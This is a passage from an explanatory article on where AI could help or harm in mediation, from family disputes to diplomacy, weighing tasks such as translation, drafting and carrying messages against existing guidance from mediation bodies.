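### When no mediator is available

The arguments for human mediators apply only where people can get one. The Family Mediation Council says the government has not raised its legal aid rates for family mediators in 25 years. Legal aid covers mediation for people on low incomes, and according to a report the council commissioned, these families might soon be unable to get it.

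Some people who are told to avoid AI would have no mediator at all. Many would ask a chatbot anyway, each partner separately, and bring two sets of advice to their next argument. One AI that heard both sides and tried to help them agree could be better than two that each heard one. No experiment has tested this, although one would be fairly easy to run with ordinary disputes.

The argument for AI mediation is strongest when the stakes are high but neither side can frighten the other, as when two siblings divide a family farm. It is weakest after abuse, because a frightened parent without a mediator may still be able to get a court order or help from a domestic violence service, and an AI that keeps her negotiating could delay both. An official who offers an AI mediator to save money could also remove the pressure to pay for human ones, making a stopgap permanent.

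Governments and the UN can usually find a diplomat to mediate in a major war, but smaller conflicts, such as a feud between villages over a well, may get no outside help. The villagers might use an AI to prepare for talks, translate or draft an agreement while a local elder whom both villages know does the mediating.

### Which tasks could AI take on?

The mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed wanted AI help with some tasks much more than others. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI that supported the session without taking it over, and ten wanted live notes or suggested questions. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one mediator said could take seven hours.

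The mediators disagreed about proposals from AI. A divorce mediator thought an AI could tell people that their chances in court were poor, which she felt she couldn't do as a neutral party. Another mediator had seen an AI suggest a settlement figure that then dominated the talks and stalled them. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also worry about bluffing, because software could give a lawyer's inflated demand the same weight as what the client really needs.

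Even translation, which seems safer than mediation, is risky in diplomacy because a vague phrase may be deliberate. The Camp David agreement built on UN Security Council Resolution 242, passed after the 1967 war. The resolution's English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the war, which need not mean all of them, while the French can be read as "from the territories". Diplomats have argued about the difference ever since. An AI translator that made the English clearer would have taken a side in that dispute.

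| Task | What the parties rely on | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Secrecy of what they reveal | Students' trust rose about as much as with professionals, but nobody had anything to fear |
| Translation | Accuracy, including deliberate vagueness | Good for everyday text, with little evidence from mediation |
| Drafting | Little, if both sides check every word | Strongest: people often endorsed AI drafts or adopted them |
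| Carrying messages | Secrecy and honest reporting | Weak: AI can calm the wording, but experiments have not tested whether people believe its reports |
| Proposing terms | Judgement and impartiality | Mixed: more trade-offs than novices suggested, but no clear drop in impasses |
| Guaranteeing | Someone who will act if a side cheats | None: software can monitor or hold money, but a court or state must enforce |

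AI is safest where the parties can check its work before they rely on it. Both sides can read a draft, but they usually can't check the AI's report of what the other side said in private. This makes having AI carry messages between them riskier than it looks, and any secret it leaks can't be taken back.

Most proposed safeguards rely on a person to keep the software from doing harm. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells mediators to check an AI's output by hand, get clients' consent, consider whether a tool creates safety risks or makes them look partial, and find out where it stores data. It also tells them to reconsider a tool whenever its maker updates it. In peace talks that last for years, the mediator might do better to use the same version throughout, so that neither side wonders whether an update has changed how the software treats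 them.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest giving AI narrower jobs than rating a couple's risk. A mediator could ask it to point out any evidence of coercion in a session, or the lack of it, and the mediator would then judge that evidence. Mediators could also use AI to rehearse a difficult session beforehand, when a mistake would hurt nobody.

*Using AI in family law*, Legal Aid NSW's guidance for people in New South Wales, Australia, forbids using AI to record or transcribe a mediation. This protects a frightened parent from finding her words in the other parent's files. It also rules out the kind of record that might have settled the dispute over what Begin promised Carter. A short note of what the parties have agreed, which both approve before they leave, would keep most of the benefit of a record without storing everything they said.

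For wars, Guterres called for direct lines of communication between the parties to prevent miscalculation, and said people must not use AI as an excuse to escape responsibility. In mediation, that would mean naming the person who decides whether to pass on a message, propose terms or stop a session. If an AI suspects that one parent is in danger, it should alert that person privately and leave the other parent's screen unchanged, because a visible warning could increase the danger.
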